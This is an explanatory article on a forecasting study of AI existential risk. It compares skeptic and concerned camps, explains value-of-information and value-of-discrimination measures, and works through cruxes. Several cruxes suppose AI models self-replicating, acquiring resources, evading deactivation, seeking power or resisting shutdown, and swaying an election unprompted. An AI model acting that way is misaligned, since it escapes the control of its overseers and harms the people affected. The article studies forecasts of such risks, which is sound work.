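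The two camps' medians differ by at least ten percentage points on 21 of the 33 events and by five or less on eight. Percentage points understate some of the disagreement about unlikely events. The camps are less than two points apart on whether AI will sway an election, but the concerned camp's forecast is nearly seven times the skeptics', and on the two AI disasters it is 45 times as high.

The concerned camp expected faster technical progress in some areas but not others. The skeptics gave slightly higher odds to reliable coding and twice the odds to a famous mathematical result, though they expected less of robots and of sudden gains in efficiency. The camps differed most on whether governments would require testing, which the skeptics thought less likely. Skeptics often argued that society would respond well to early signs of danger, but they also thought AI was unlikely to do much harm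 by 2030, which would give governments less reason to act.

The question about required testing is also useful for comparing the camps' accuracy, because either answer would clearly favor one of them. Based on the median forecasts, a "yes" would favor the concerned camp by 8 to 1, and a "no" would favor the skeptics by 4.5 to 1. Both camps thought most of the other events were unlikely, so a "no" on those questions would be little evidence of who forecasts better.

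Some of the gaps may come from the wording, since two people with the same expectations about AI could give very different answers if they disagreed about what would count. One concerned participant, under the alias Wesley, complained that the question about peer-reviewed examples of convergent sub-goals depended so heavily on who judged them that any forecast was "essentially meaningless". A skeptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed to show such behavior and expected more to follow.

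### When participants had an hour

The three events that FRI asked about twice give some idea of how stable the quick forecasts were.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, ten minutes | Skeptics, ten minutes | Concerned, one hour | Skeptics, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds dangerous autonomous capabilities | 40% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second with a higher threshold | 9% | 0.2% | 5% | 0.25% |
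| The US adopts proposed AI policies (at least four in the quick version, five in the longer one) | 65% | 15% | 36% | 50% |

The policies came from a list of 12 tentative ideas that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published in April 2023. In the ten-minute round, the concerned camp thought it far more likely than the skeptics did that the United States would carry out at least four of them, but in the longer round the skeptics gave the higher forecast. The longer version required five policies instead of four, which should have lowered everyone's forecasts, yet the skeptics' median more than tripled. Perhaps they read the list more closely, or noticed the growing interest in AI in Washington that spring. Because of this reversal, the 65% and 15% forecasts are weak evidence of a lasting disagreement about policy. The 70-point gap on required testing should also be treated with some caution,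 because participants never went back to that question for an hour.

The disagreement about METR was more robust. FRI's longer version of the question required METR or a similar project to conclude that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. Evaluators could rely on tests that closely simulate real conditions. Eight of the eleven skeptics gave this a chance of 4% or less, but the two groups overlapped. Skeptics' forecasts went as high as 25%, and concerned participants' went as low as 3%.

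The exceptions had more to do with testing than with AI itself. Some skeptics with higher forecasts thought evaluators might announce a "yes" on weak evidence. Blake, a skeptic who gave 15%, would have given a much lower forecast if the question had been about a model doing these things unprompted in the real world. Ume, a concerned participant who gave 6%, doubted that anyone would think it wise to test such abilities in an open enough environment. Zoe, also in the concerned camp, thought it would be hard for a model to hide its copies because cloud computing leaves so many records.

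### Why the 2022 agreement does not carry over

In the tournament, the most and least concerned thirds gave similar median forecasts on most of the shorter-run questions. The 2023 camps disagreed on many of theirs, probably in part because of how the questions were chosen. FRI and the participants had searched for events that might divide the camps or change someone's mind, and kept the most promising. The 33 events are therefore not a fair sample of what may happen by 2030, and the 21 large gaps don't show how often the camps would disagree about the near future in general.

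The form of the questions probably mattered too. On many tournament questions, forecasters estimated an amount or a date, so similar medians could hide disagreement about extremes. In the 2023 collaboration, participants estimated the probability of particular events, many of them dramatic and unlikely, so their answers showed such disagreement directly.

Some of the participants were different too, and GPT-4 came out between the two studies. FRI asked the 2023 camps only about the new events. Asking them the tournament's shorter-run AI questions as well would have helped separate these explanations.

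## How the studies measured what an answer would be worth

FRI's 2023 study used two measures to rank questions by how much people would learn from the answers about the ultimate question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Value of information (VOI) is how much one person expects an answer to improve their forecast on the ultimate question. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much an answer should reduce the disagreement between two people on that question, on average.

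Both measures use the same three forecasts. For each crux, participants gave the probability of an existential catastrophe, P(U); the probability that the crux would resolve as yes, P(C); and the probability of catastrophe if it did, P(U|C). FRI calculated the probability of catastrophe if the crux resolved as no, P(U|not C), from these three.

### Why the average change is zero

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If AI did this, the person would raise their forecast of catastrophe to 28%. Futures in which it does contribute 35% of 28%, or 9.8 percentage points, to the present forecast of 20%. The other 10.2 points must come from the remaining 65% of futures, so the forecast if AI doesn't do this must be 10.2 divided by 65, or about 15.7%.

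The person therefore expects a 35% chance of a rise of 8 points and a 65% chance of a fall of about 4.3 points. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out. This is true for any forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with each other, because someone who expected to become more worried on average would already have a reason to be more worried.

The direction of the change can still be predictable, as Carlsmith explained in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). In one example, someone is 80% sure that a future AI model will be frighteningly capable. They put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes their present forecast 42%. This person will probably become more worried, because their forecast has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points. But it has a 20% chance of falling by 32 points, so the average change is zero.

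The skeptic who started at 0.000001% and saw a good chance of moving upward was right to call that forecast too low. It could fall by at most 0.000001 percentage points, which is too little to offset the possible rises.

When FRI writes about an expected update, it therefore means the expected size of the change, whichever direction it takes.

### Value of information

To measure size, FRI used the log score, a standard way of scoring forecasts. It is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores zero, and worse forecasts score lower. FRI used base-10 logarithms, so someone who gives catastrophe a 20% chance will score about −0.70 if it happens and −0.10 if it doesn't. Weighting these scores by 20% and 80% gives their expected score, about −0.217. VOI is how much they expect this score to improve once they know the answer to the crux.

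The formula uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much better a forecaster would score, on average, by replacing an old forecast *q* with a new forecast *p*, if *p* is the right one:

KL(p ‖ q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

VOI is the average of this gain over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C) ‖ P(U))

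In the first example, moving from 20% to 28% gives a KL divergence of about 0.0080, and moving from 20% to 15.7% gives about 0.0027. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives a VOI of about 0.0045.

That number is hard to interpret without knowing the most that any question could achieve. The best possible question would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen, raising the person's expected score from −0.217 to zero. The maximum VOI is therefore 0.217, and the example question achieves about 2.1% of it. FRI calls this figure the percent of maximum. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used the same measure in a later FRI study, *Conditional Trees*. They interpret it as the share of a person's uncertainty about the ultimate question that the answer would remove, on average.

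A low percentage can therefore correspond to a noticeable change in someone's forecast. Someone who goes from 20% to 28% has become considerably more worried, but is still very unsure whether there will be a catastrophe. The example question would rank among the better ones for the concerned camp.

A question has no value if the person's forecast would be the same whatever the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the study's data and code, gives the example of a skeptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 3% and the chance of a set of severe AI-assisted cyberattacks at 15%. The skeptic would still have said 3% after the attacks, so the question's value of information (VOI) was zero, even though its answer was quite uncertain.

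### Why FRI used logarithms

KL divergence matches the value of information for some decision-makers, such as a forecaster whose pay depends on their log score. The average change in percentage points would be a simpler measure, but Frankel and Kamenica (2019) showed in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* that there is no possible decision-maker for whom ordinary distances between an old and a new belief match the value of information.

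Rosenberg and colleagues also had a practical reason for using logarithms. Many of their participants gave very low forecasts, and the researchers thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Logarithms only partly reflect that view. The change from 15% to 18% is 30 times as large in percentage points and still almost nine times as large in KL divergence. The change from 0.1% to 0.2% is larger only as a share of each person's maximum, at about 4.9% compared with 0.8%. Percent of maximum is therefore better than raw VOI for comparing the two camps.

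### What people were asked to imagine

Both measures depend on people predicting how they would react to an event years away, and Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt such predictions. In an earlier report, Carlsmith had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%, which implied a risk of only about 8% if such AI did exist. Carlsmith soon decided that 8% was too low, because anyone actually faced with machines that surpassed humans in science and strategy would be much more worried. If FRI's participants made the same mistake, their answers understate how much some events would change their views. People can also make the opposite mistake, since an AI achievement that sounds alarming in advance may seem ordinary when it arrives.

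The question's wording was also ambiguous. FRI asked for the probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively", which participants could read as asking about the effect of the event itself or about everything the event would reveal about the world in 2030. For example, strict AI regulation might make a catastrophe less likely, but its passage might also be a sign that AI had become dangerous enough to frighten governments. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants used the second reading. A high VOI therefore shows that a participant considers an event good evidence about the risk, but not that the event would change the risk.

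FRI also asked about each crux separately. Several answers may provide the same information, so adding up the VOI of ten questions doesn't show how much someone would learn from all ten answers.

### The ceiling on a low forecast

The maximum VOI is lower for someone who is nearly certain, because they have less left to learn. It is about 0.24 for a person who gives catastrophe a 25% chance, the concerned camp's median at the start of the study. For a person at 0.1%, the skeptics' starting median, it is about 0.0034, or roughly one seventieth as much.

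This limit comes from how coherent beliefs change, not from FRI's choice of formula. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, proved that a coherent person expects their beliefs to move by as much as they expect their uncertainty to fall. They measured movement by squaring each change in a forecast. On that scale, the person at 25% can expect almost 190 times as much movement as the person at 0.1% by the time both know the truth.

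A related limit applies to large changes of mind. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% might later reach 1%. The present forecast is an average of the forecasts the skeptic might later hold, weighted by how likely each is. Since none of those can be below zero, the chance of reaching 1% can be at most 0.1% divided by 1%, or 10%, and it can be that high only if the forecast falls to zero in every other case. If the forecast would otherwise fall only to 0.05%, the chance can be at most about 5%.

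Carlsmith says that, as a general rule, nobody should think their forecast has more than a 10% chance of rising tenfold, or more than a 50% chance of doubling. This rule can show that a forecast is too low. For example, someone may put the risk below 0.1% because the arguments for it haven't passed conventional academic review. If they also think there is a 10% chance that a leading journal will publish those arguments, and would then raise their forecast above 1%, it should already be higher.

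The same limit does not apply to falling forecasts. A skeptic at 0.1% can give at most a 0.4% chance that their forecast will ever reach 25%, but a concerned person at 25% can coherently give about a 76% chance that theirs will fall to 1%, if they would otherwise become certain of catastrophe. So the camps could more easily converge through the concerned participants becoming less worried than through the skeptics becoming much more worried.

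The small updates that skeptics expected therefore follow partly from arithmetic, because a skeptic who expected to move several percentage points on average would have contradicted their own forecast. The small updates don't show that the skeptics were stubborn or that FRI's questions were bad.

The percent of maximum only partly corrects for this. It accounts for the fact that a skeptic has less to learn, but it compares each question with one that would reveal the answer for certain. A question about a fairly likely event can come much closer to that standard for a concerned person than for a skeptic.

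For a forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, the most informative event with a 20% chance of happening would make catastrophe certain, and its absence would lower the forecast to about 6%. A question about that event would achieve 67% of the maximum. For a forecaster at 0.1%, an event with a 20% chance can't make catastrophe certain, because it is 200 times as likely as catastrophe. Even if catastrophe could happen only after the event, it would raise the forecast only to 0.5%, and the question would achieve about 20% of the maximum.

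Skeptics also need larger proportional changes to get the same score. In the example that scored 2.1% of the maximum, the forecast rose by two fifths or fell by about a fifth. With the same 35% chance of a yes, a forecast of 0.1% would have to rise to about 0.18% or fall to about 0.06% for a similar score. Participants who rounded such small numbers, or didn't bother to adjust them, would have recorded no change, giving a VOI of zero.

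### Value of discrimination

VOD measures how much a question would bring two people's forecasts closer together. A question can be very informative to one person without doing this at all. FRI first calculated two people's disagreement on the ultimate question by adding the KL divergences between their forecasts in both directions. One direction gives what the first person would gain in log score by adopting the second person's forecast if the second person were right. The other gives what the second would gain by adopting the first's forecast if the first were right.

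FRI then calculated the same sum for the forecasts participants would hold if the answer were yes and if it were no, and averaged the two results, weighting each by how likely that answer was. VOD is the present disagreement minus this average.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two people who disagree about whether AGI will arrive.

| Forecast | Person who expects AGI | Person who doubts it |
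|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 99% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe, as things stand | 60% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe if AGI arrives | 60% | 60% |
| AI catastrophe if it doesn't | 60% | 0.4% |

Their disagreement is now about 1.28. If AGI arrives, both will give catastrophe a 60% chance and the disagreement will fall to zero. If it doesn't, the doubter will become less worried and the disagreement will grow to about 1.53.

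To average these results, FRI needed one probability for an event that one person considered almost certain and the other almost impossible. It used the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of the two odds multiplied together. Here the odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, so the combined odds are even and the combined probability is 50%. Half of 1.53 is about 0.765, which makes the VOD about 0.52. Dividing that by the present disagreement gives a percent of maximum of about 40%.

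The person who expects AGI is almost sure that the disagreement will vanish, while the doubter is almost sure that it will grow. The VOD of 0.52 is therefore based on a 50% probability that lies halfway between their views and that neither of them believes.

FRI calls a question with a positive VOD a convergent crux, because knowing the answer should reduce the two people's disagreement on average. A question with a negative VOD is a divergent crux, because knowing the answer should increase it. The best convergent cruxes are events that both people would interpret the same way but don't consider equally likely. In another of Rosenberg and colleagues' examples, one person puts the chance of AI extinction at 1% and the other at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only because one thinks such growth has a 1%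 chance and the other thinks it has a 44% chance. Learning whether it happened would remove more than 99% of their disagreement.

How FRI combined the two people's probabilities can determine whether a crux counts as convergent or divergent. In the earlier example, Anna put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and would go to 35% if an event happened and 5% if it didn't, while Ben would stay at 1% either way. Both gave the event a 50% chance. For Anna, this question has about 15% of the maximum VOI. But the average disagreement between her and Ben would grow by about 16%, because it would increase more after a yes than it would decrease after a no.

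If Ben instead gives the event only a 5% chance and nothing else changes, the combined probability of a yes falls from 50% to about 19%, so the outcome in which Anna becomes less worried gets much more weight. The question now removes about half of their disagreement on average, although the answer changes Ben's view of catastrophe no more than before. A convergent crux may therefore depend on the skeptic being at least partly right about the near future. Anna, who still gives the event a 50% chance, should expect the answer to increase their disagreement.

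FRI's researchers calculated the VOI of each crux for every participant and reported each camp's median. They calculated VOD for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant and reported the median.

They also calculated how much each camp should expect the other to learn, by combining one camp's reactions to an event with the other camp's probability that it would happen. Most skeptics thought dangerous autonomous abilities were very unlikely to appear by 2030, so they expected to learn little from whether evaluators found them. When FRI used the concerned camp's probabilities instead, the skeptics' median VOI on that question was about 120 times as high. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that when such differences arise, the camps could bet on how surprised one of them will be.

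### What an onlooker could learn

VOI and VOD measure how participants expect the answers to change their own views. For someone in neither camp who wants to know which camp forecasts better, the relevant measure is the likelihood ratio, which doesn't depend on whether anyone in either camp would change their mind about 2100.

In the one-hour forecasts, the concerned camp gave a median probability of 25%, and the skeptics 1%, that METR (an organization that tests AI models) or a similar group would find dangerous autonomous capabilities by the end of 2030. A yes would favor the concerned camp's forecast by 25 to 1, and a no would favor the skeptics' by 99 to 75, or about 1.3 to 1. These ratios, and the figures that follow from them, were calculated from the camps' medians and do not appear in Rosenberg and colleagues' report.

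An onlooker who began by trusting both camps equally would be about 96% confident in the concerned camp's view after a yes. After a no, that confidence would fall only from 50% to about 43%. The onlooker should expect a no, because the average of the two forecasts gives only a 13% chance of a yes. Overall, the question achieves about 11% of the maximum VOI on which camp forecasts better. An onlooker could therefore learn a fair amount about the forecasters from a single question while barely changing their own view about 2100.

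The onlooker could then use this to revise their own forecast for 2100. If they averaged the camps' final medians of 20% and 0.12%, they would start at about 10%. If neither camp changed its view, the onlooker would move to about 19% after a yes and just under 9% after a no, because they would give more weight to whichever camp had forecast METR's finding better. As with Anna and Ben, this reweighting makes sense only if accuracy about 2030 is a sign of accuracy about 2100.

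## Which 2030 questions were worth most, and how little that was

Neither camp expected to learn much about 2100 from any single question about 2030. The concerned camp's best question had a median value of 2.43% of the maximum, and the skeptics' best had 1.15%. Rosenberg and colleagues had hoped to find better questions. The results are still useful because they show which events each camp would treat as evidence and how differently the camps would interpret the same event.

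### What each camp most wanted to know

The table lists the five questions that FRI ranked highest for each camp by value of information (VOI), with the median percent of maximum in both camps. The concerned camp's top five includes both the ten-minute and one-hour versions of the METR question.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI catastrophe | 2.43% | 0% |
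| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | under 0.01% |
| METR finds dangerous autonomous capabilities (ten minutes) | 1.74% | 0.05% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a solution in principle | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| METR finds dangerous autonomous capabilities (one hour) | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts existential risk from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
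| Top superforecasters expect technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |
| AI intentionally sways a democratic election without human direction | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 0.38% | 0.04% |
| The US and China belong to an intergovernmental body on AI safety standards | 0.71% | 0.03% |

A score of 2.43% can still mean a large change in a participant's forecast. The median participant on that question, alias Riley, put the chance of catastrophe at 30%. Riley gave a 20% chance that three of the five researchers, who include Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, would say they had halved their estimates. Riley's own estimate would fall to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't.

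For both camps, the most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median skeptic would put the risk at 1% if the superforecasters became much more worried and at 0.02% if they didn't. The question about alignment researchers' opinions was worth nothing to the median skeptic. A skeptic called Gus explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they weren't convincing now, a later change of mind might not be a reason to follow them.

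Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple deference. They think participants assumed that if people they trust had changed their minds by 2030, surprising evidence must have persuaded them. That assumption is reasonable, but nobody had to say what the evidence would be, so these questions are a poor guide to what would settle the dispute. The skeptics' second-ranked question has the same weakness. It concerns technology that could cause extinction, which fits the skeptics' argument that killing everyone is hard, but FRI asked only whether top superforecasters would expect such technology.

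Rosenberg and colleagues found no overlap between the two camps' top questions, apart from those about peers, but this result depends on their choice to rank by raw VOI. Raw VOI puts the one-hour METR question eighth for the skeptics. Percent of maximum puts it second, at 0.90%, and is the fairer measure here because the skeptics' own forecasts ranged from 0.0000001% to 3%. Ranked that way, METR's findings are in the top five for both camps.

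### Each participant's own best question

A group's median may not reflect individuals who place a high value on one question, so FRI also identified each participant's most valuable question. The median value of these questions was 5.29% of the maximum among the concerned and 9.53% among the skeptics. The averages were higher, at 11.0% and 16.5%, so a few people placed a much higher value on their top question than the rest of their group did.

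Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate such scores with two examples. A concerned participant who starts at 25% might consider an event 20% likely and expect to move to 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it didn't. A skeptic who starts at 1% might also consider an event 20% likely, and expect to move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't.

The questions that individual skeptics found most valuable were worth about eight times as much as the best question for their camp as a whole, which suggests they disagreed about which events mattered. But the individual figures are probably somewhat too high. Each is the largest of up to 36 answers, and the largest of many rough answers tends to be too large. Participants gave most of these answers in about ten minutes.

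Rosenberg and colleagues write at one point that any specific near-term question could explain roughly 5–10% of the disagreement between the camps. But the figures they refer to measure how much the best questions would reduce one person's uncertainty, not the disagreement between two people. The best question for reducing disagreement reached about 5%.

Waiting longer would mainly help the concerned participants. A question about explosive economic growth by 2070 was worth 8.93% of the maximum to the median concerned participant, but only 0.02% to the median skeptic. The 8.93% is more than the median value of participants' own best 2030 questions.

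### The questions worth nothing

Six questions had no value for the median person in either camp:

- whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year
- whether AI alone would produce five published review articles and five top-ten apps
- whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing convergent sub-goals
- whether a panel from other sciences would agree that most intelligent agents pursue such sub-goals
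- whether AI would divide US voters by party
- whether the US would require testing of AI systems before deployment

The camps had disagreed more about required testing than about any other event. But each camp's median forecast of catastrophe was the same with or without the requirement, at 21% for the concerned experts and 0.1% for the skeptics.

The economic growth question was a more surprising failure, because people who argue about AI often treat faster growth as an early sign of transformation. More than half of the participants in each camp did not consider it relevant. Many thought 4% growth would be unremarkable, and one noted that the US had exceeded it in the late 1990s. Another thought large economic gains from AI could be a good sign, because AI would have to be aligned enough to be useful, or a bad sign, because it would also be more capable. A question can therefore have a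 value of zero either because the event seems irrelevant or because its effects cancel out.

In other cases, the problem was probably the wording. Both camps considered convergent sub-goals important to the debate, and related questions, such as the one about METR, did fairly well. But Ume, a concerned participant, thought four published examples would not be very hard to produce. Gus thought such examples would just mean that people wouldn't trust AI to act on its own.

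Questions about technical milestones were worth little more. Reliable coding was worth 0.48% of the maximum to the median concerned participant, robot assembly 0.46%, and a solution to a famous mathematical problem 0.29%. All three were worth nothing to the median skeptic. Of the 33 ten-minute questions, 17 had no value for the median skeptic and 7 had none for the median concerned participant.

### The METR question, worked for one pair

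Value of discrimination (VOD) is measured for pairs of people, here a skeptic and a concerned participant. Counting both versions, the METR question had the highest VOD for 49 of the 121 pairs. The next best question, on whether AI would write and deploy better AI software unprompted, had the highest VOD for only seven.

For the median pair, the one-hour version would remove 5.35% of the disagreement. That pair was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant.

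| Forecast | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the capabilities by the end of 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, as things stand | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| AI catastrophe if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| AI catastrophe if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would widen the gap by more than seven points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more. A no would narrow it by 3.5 points, and the question counts as convergent only because a no is more likely.

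To average the two outcomes, FRI combined Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5% into a single probability of about 22.2%, using the geometric mean of their odds. Weighting the two gaps by 22.2% and 77.8% gives an expected gap of about 21.7 percentage points, a fall of one point. Rosenberg and colleagues slightly overstate the fall, giving 1.2 points and a gap of 21.48, because they applied a 5.35% reduction, calculated on VOD's logarithmic scale, to the gap in percentage points.

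Even the fall of one point depends on whose probability one uses. With Yael's 31.5% chance of a yes, the expected gap is 22.7 points, exactly what it is now. With Blake's 15%, it is about 20.9 points. Yael can't coherently expect to become less worried on average, and Blake's forecast barely changes, so Yael has no reason to expect them to converge. Blake does, because Blake thinks Yael overestimates the chance of a yes. The figure of about 5% is a compromise between these two views.

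The same logic answers a complaint about the whole study. The writer David Chapman took the lack of movement as proof that nobody involved responds to evidence. The blogger thezvi replied in *AI #55* that people who talk to opponents and predictably converge on the middle are reasoning badly.

Blake is not a typical skeptic on this question. The median skeptic gave a yes only a 1% chance but would respond to it by raising the forecast of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. Because skeptics consider a yes so unlikely, their response to it adds little to the expected convergence. Most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned camp, whose median would fall from 25% to 22.78% after a no, since they would be reassured that several more years of progress had passed without these abilities appearing. Convergence would therefore come late, because METR could report a yes at any time, but nobody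 can be sure of a no until the end of 2030.

Participants also disagreed about what a yes would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues say in one place that nearly all participants would find it alarming, but they also report that the concerned camp was split. Xander would add ten percentage points because dangerous AI would seem closer. Zoe would be a bit less worried, because a yes would mean that evaluators were good enough to catch such behavior by 2030. Riley expected both effects and didn't know which would be larger. Among the skeptics, only James said that a yes would probably not be a path to disaster. James argued that the abilities might barely meet the standard and that their discovery would probably lead people to work harder on safeguards.

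Other convergent questions would reduce disagreement less. The median pair's disagreement would shrink by 2.81% if they learned whether a robot could assemble a complex model car, and by 1.43% if they learned whether the computing power needed for top performance had dropped 100-fold within a month. Both camps saw such a sudden drop as a sign that AI was improving itself. Again, much of the expected convergence would come if no such drop occurred, in which case the concerned camp's median would fall to about 23%.

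### Questions that would widen the gap

The concerned camp's most valuable question was whether the alignment researchers had halved their estimates. Learning the answer would also increase the disagreement between the camps more than learning the answer to any other question, by about 10% for the median pair.

That pair was Riley, at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic at 0.0000001%. Riley gave the researchers a 20% chance of changing their minds, and Claire gave them 1%. If they did, Riley would drop to 15% and Claire would not move, so the gap between them would halve from 30 points to 15. But combining their two estimates gives that outcome a probability of less than 5%. If the researchers did not change their minds, which is far more likely, Riley would go up to about 34% and Claire would still not move. On average, the gap would grow to about 33 points.

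Several other divergent questions were about good news that the concerned camp did not expect. Both camps gave a 5% chance that most people who had thought carefully about alignment would accept a solution in principle. If that happened, the median concerned participant would lower their risk estimate to 2%, while the median skeptic would stay at 0.1%. A language model that could never describe violence would lower the concerned camp's median to 8%, mainly because the question required robust theoretical reasoning to show that it worked, which would mean researchers understood such models far better than they did in 2023. When good news of this kind doesn't come, the concerned camp becomes slightly more worried and the skeptics' estimates don't change.

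### Alarms that the skeptics did not expect

Some events would raise the median skeptic's forecast to at least ten times its starting level. In the one-hour forecasts, the median would go to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters, the second with a higher threshold for deaths or damage, and to 1% if either METR found dangerous capabilities or an AI intentionally swayed an election.

The two disasters would count heavily because they would contradict the skeptics' expectations about both how much harm AI would do by 2030 and how well society would respond.

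But the median skeptic gave none of these events more than a 1% chance. If someone puts the risk at 0.1%, gives METR's finding a 1% chance, and would raise their estimate to 1% if it happened, they will lower it only to about 0.09% if it doesn't. Such red flags could rank low because skeptics did not expect to see them, even though they would be strong evidence against the skeptics' view.

The skeptics' median was already low, so it could not fall as far. It would drop to 0.05% if corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, and only to 0.09% if international agreements enforced a six-month pause.

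### One question at a time

The figure of about 5% is for one question, but nearly all of the questions will have resolved by 2030. FRI asked about each event separately, so the combined effect of the answers could be much larger or hardly larger.

Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% sees all three alarms, each of which alone would multiply the odds of catastrophe by ten. If the alarms are independent evidence, the forecast rises to 1%, then 9%, then 50%. If they all reveal the same underlying fact, it rises to about 1% and stays there. Because of the limit on large changes of mind, the skeptic can give the rise to 50% at most a 0.2% chance. Questions about combinations of alarms would therefore have added little to what skeptics expected to learn, but they would have shown what evidence it would take to change skeptics' minds.

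When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results, it acknowledged that the events are probably correlated. For example, if METR finds power-seeking behavior, AI is also more likely to be able to write and deploy other AI. The institute listed these correlations among the questions for later research.

In the same announcement, FRI gave a reason not to expect much from any single question. It argued that if people disagree a lot, probably no single answer would greatly reduce their disagreement, because otherwise they would already disagree less. This is plausible for people who have spent eight weeks looking for such a question, but it isn't necessarily true. In Rosenberg and colleagues' own example of explosive growth, one answer removes almost all of a 39-point disagreement. FRI also conceded that better questions might exist and invited readers to suggest some.

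### How stable the answers were

Each camp had eleven people, so a few participants could change a question's rank. In FRI's uncertainty analysis, many of the questions were not reliably better or worse than others. The concerned camp's top questions were among the few whose high rank seemed robust. Even the METR question's value was unstable among the skeptics, whose median was 0.05% of the maximum in the ten-minute version and 0.90% in the one-hour version.

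The question about two AI disasters changed direction when participants had longer to consider it. In the ten-minute round, the disasters would raise the concerned camp's median forecast of catastrophe to 37%, which made them one of its biggest red flags. In the hour-long round, they would lower the median to 17%. Individual answers in that round varied widely, with one concerned participant going to 90% and another to 6%. The question went from slightly convergent in the shorter round to slightly divergent in the longer one.

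FRI also added details to the longer version, such as that ordinary military drones would not count but a terrorist's use of AI to build a much more dangerous bioweapon would. These clarifications may explain some of the change. Still, if more time and slightly clearer wording can change an answer from alarming to reassuring, the ten-minute answers are rough estimates at best, and only three of the 2030 questions got an hour.

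The results on policy were unstable too. In the ten-minute round, learning whether the US had carried out at least four of the 12 proposed AI policies would have increased the median pair's disagreement by 7.1%. In the one-hour round, the effect was almost zero. By then the skeptics' forecast for the policies had risen above the concerned camp's, which changed the weight of each outcome in the average.

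### What people say they will do, and what they do

Nobody knows how well people predict their own changes of mind. If an event doesn't happen, nobody can check how a participant would have reacted to it. Rosenberg and colleagues say they often find such forecasts hard to make and interpret. They discarded 13 answers, about 2% of the total, for being logically inconsistent.

The study contains one partial test of whether participants' forecasts change as they expect. Concerned participants often expected policy to have little effect on their forecasts. In the ten-minute round, their median forecast was 20% if the US adopted at least four of the proposed policies and about 23% if it didn't. Yet three of them became less worried during the study because of how policymakers and the public were reacting. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the stated and actual reactions seem inconsistent.

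If at least 15% of Americans named AI as the most important problem by 2030, the concerned camp's median forecast would be 25%, compared with about 21% if they didn't. But one participant lowered their forecast from 60% to 30% partly because public awareness was growing.

These reactions can be consistent. Concern in the spring of 2023 came before any disaster, while widespread alarm in 2030 might mean that something had gone badly wrong. The participants who became less worried were mostly responding to changing attitudes, which FRI's policy questions did not cover. Even so, the largest change in the study came from a kind of event that the concerned camp's answers suggested would matter little. The low values that camp gave policy questions are therefore weak evidence that policy won't change their minds.

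### How each camp reads a question

Alex Lawsen, who commented on a draft of Rosenberg and colleagues' work, suggested another reason why the camps might react differently. Suppose FRI asks whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system that defies powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may imagine a harmless program that barely meets the definition. Their forecasts of what would follow a yes will then be very different, even if they would react the same way to any particular event. So some of the apparent disagreement about what events mean may be disagreement about which events would count as a yes.

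A reader of the version that the Forecasting Research Institute posted on the forum LessWrong was unsure what the METR question meant by requiring that AI models can avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. It might mean that a model can rent space from several cloud companies and start new copies when someone deletes one, or that it can break into secure private computing clusters, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. Under the rules, the evaluators decide what standard to apply.

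Clearer wording might have made this question more valuable. Rosenberg and colleagues think that better definitions would reduce the problem but not remove it.

### Objections from readers

The camps' medians were far apart on most of the 33 events, but some readers took the low values to mean that the camps agreed about the near future. thezvi's post quotes Scott Alexander, who wrote that both groups had "pretty similar expectations" for the next decade. Ted Sanders, one of the skeptics, disputed this, and the medians support him. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement also assumed that the camps agreed, and argued that lasting differences in personality, such as openness to strange ideas, must explain the gap over 2100. Personality may still matter, but the commenter's argument depends on a near-term agreement that the medians don't show.

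Other readers objected to the choice of participants. FRI had picked the skeptics because they gave low forecasts, so their failure to move was weaker evidence than it would have been in a random group. One of the two domain experts among the skeptics replied that the skeptics could still have started low and moved up by a few points once debate exposed flaws in their reasoning. The choice also affects the value of the questions. By FRI's measure, someone who puts the risk at 5% has about 25 times as much to learn as someone at 0.1%. FRI left out people with middling views, who might have found some of the same questions more useful.

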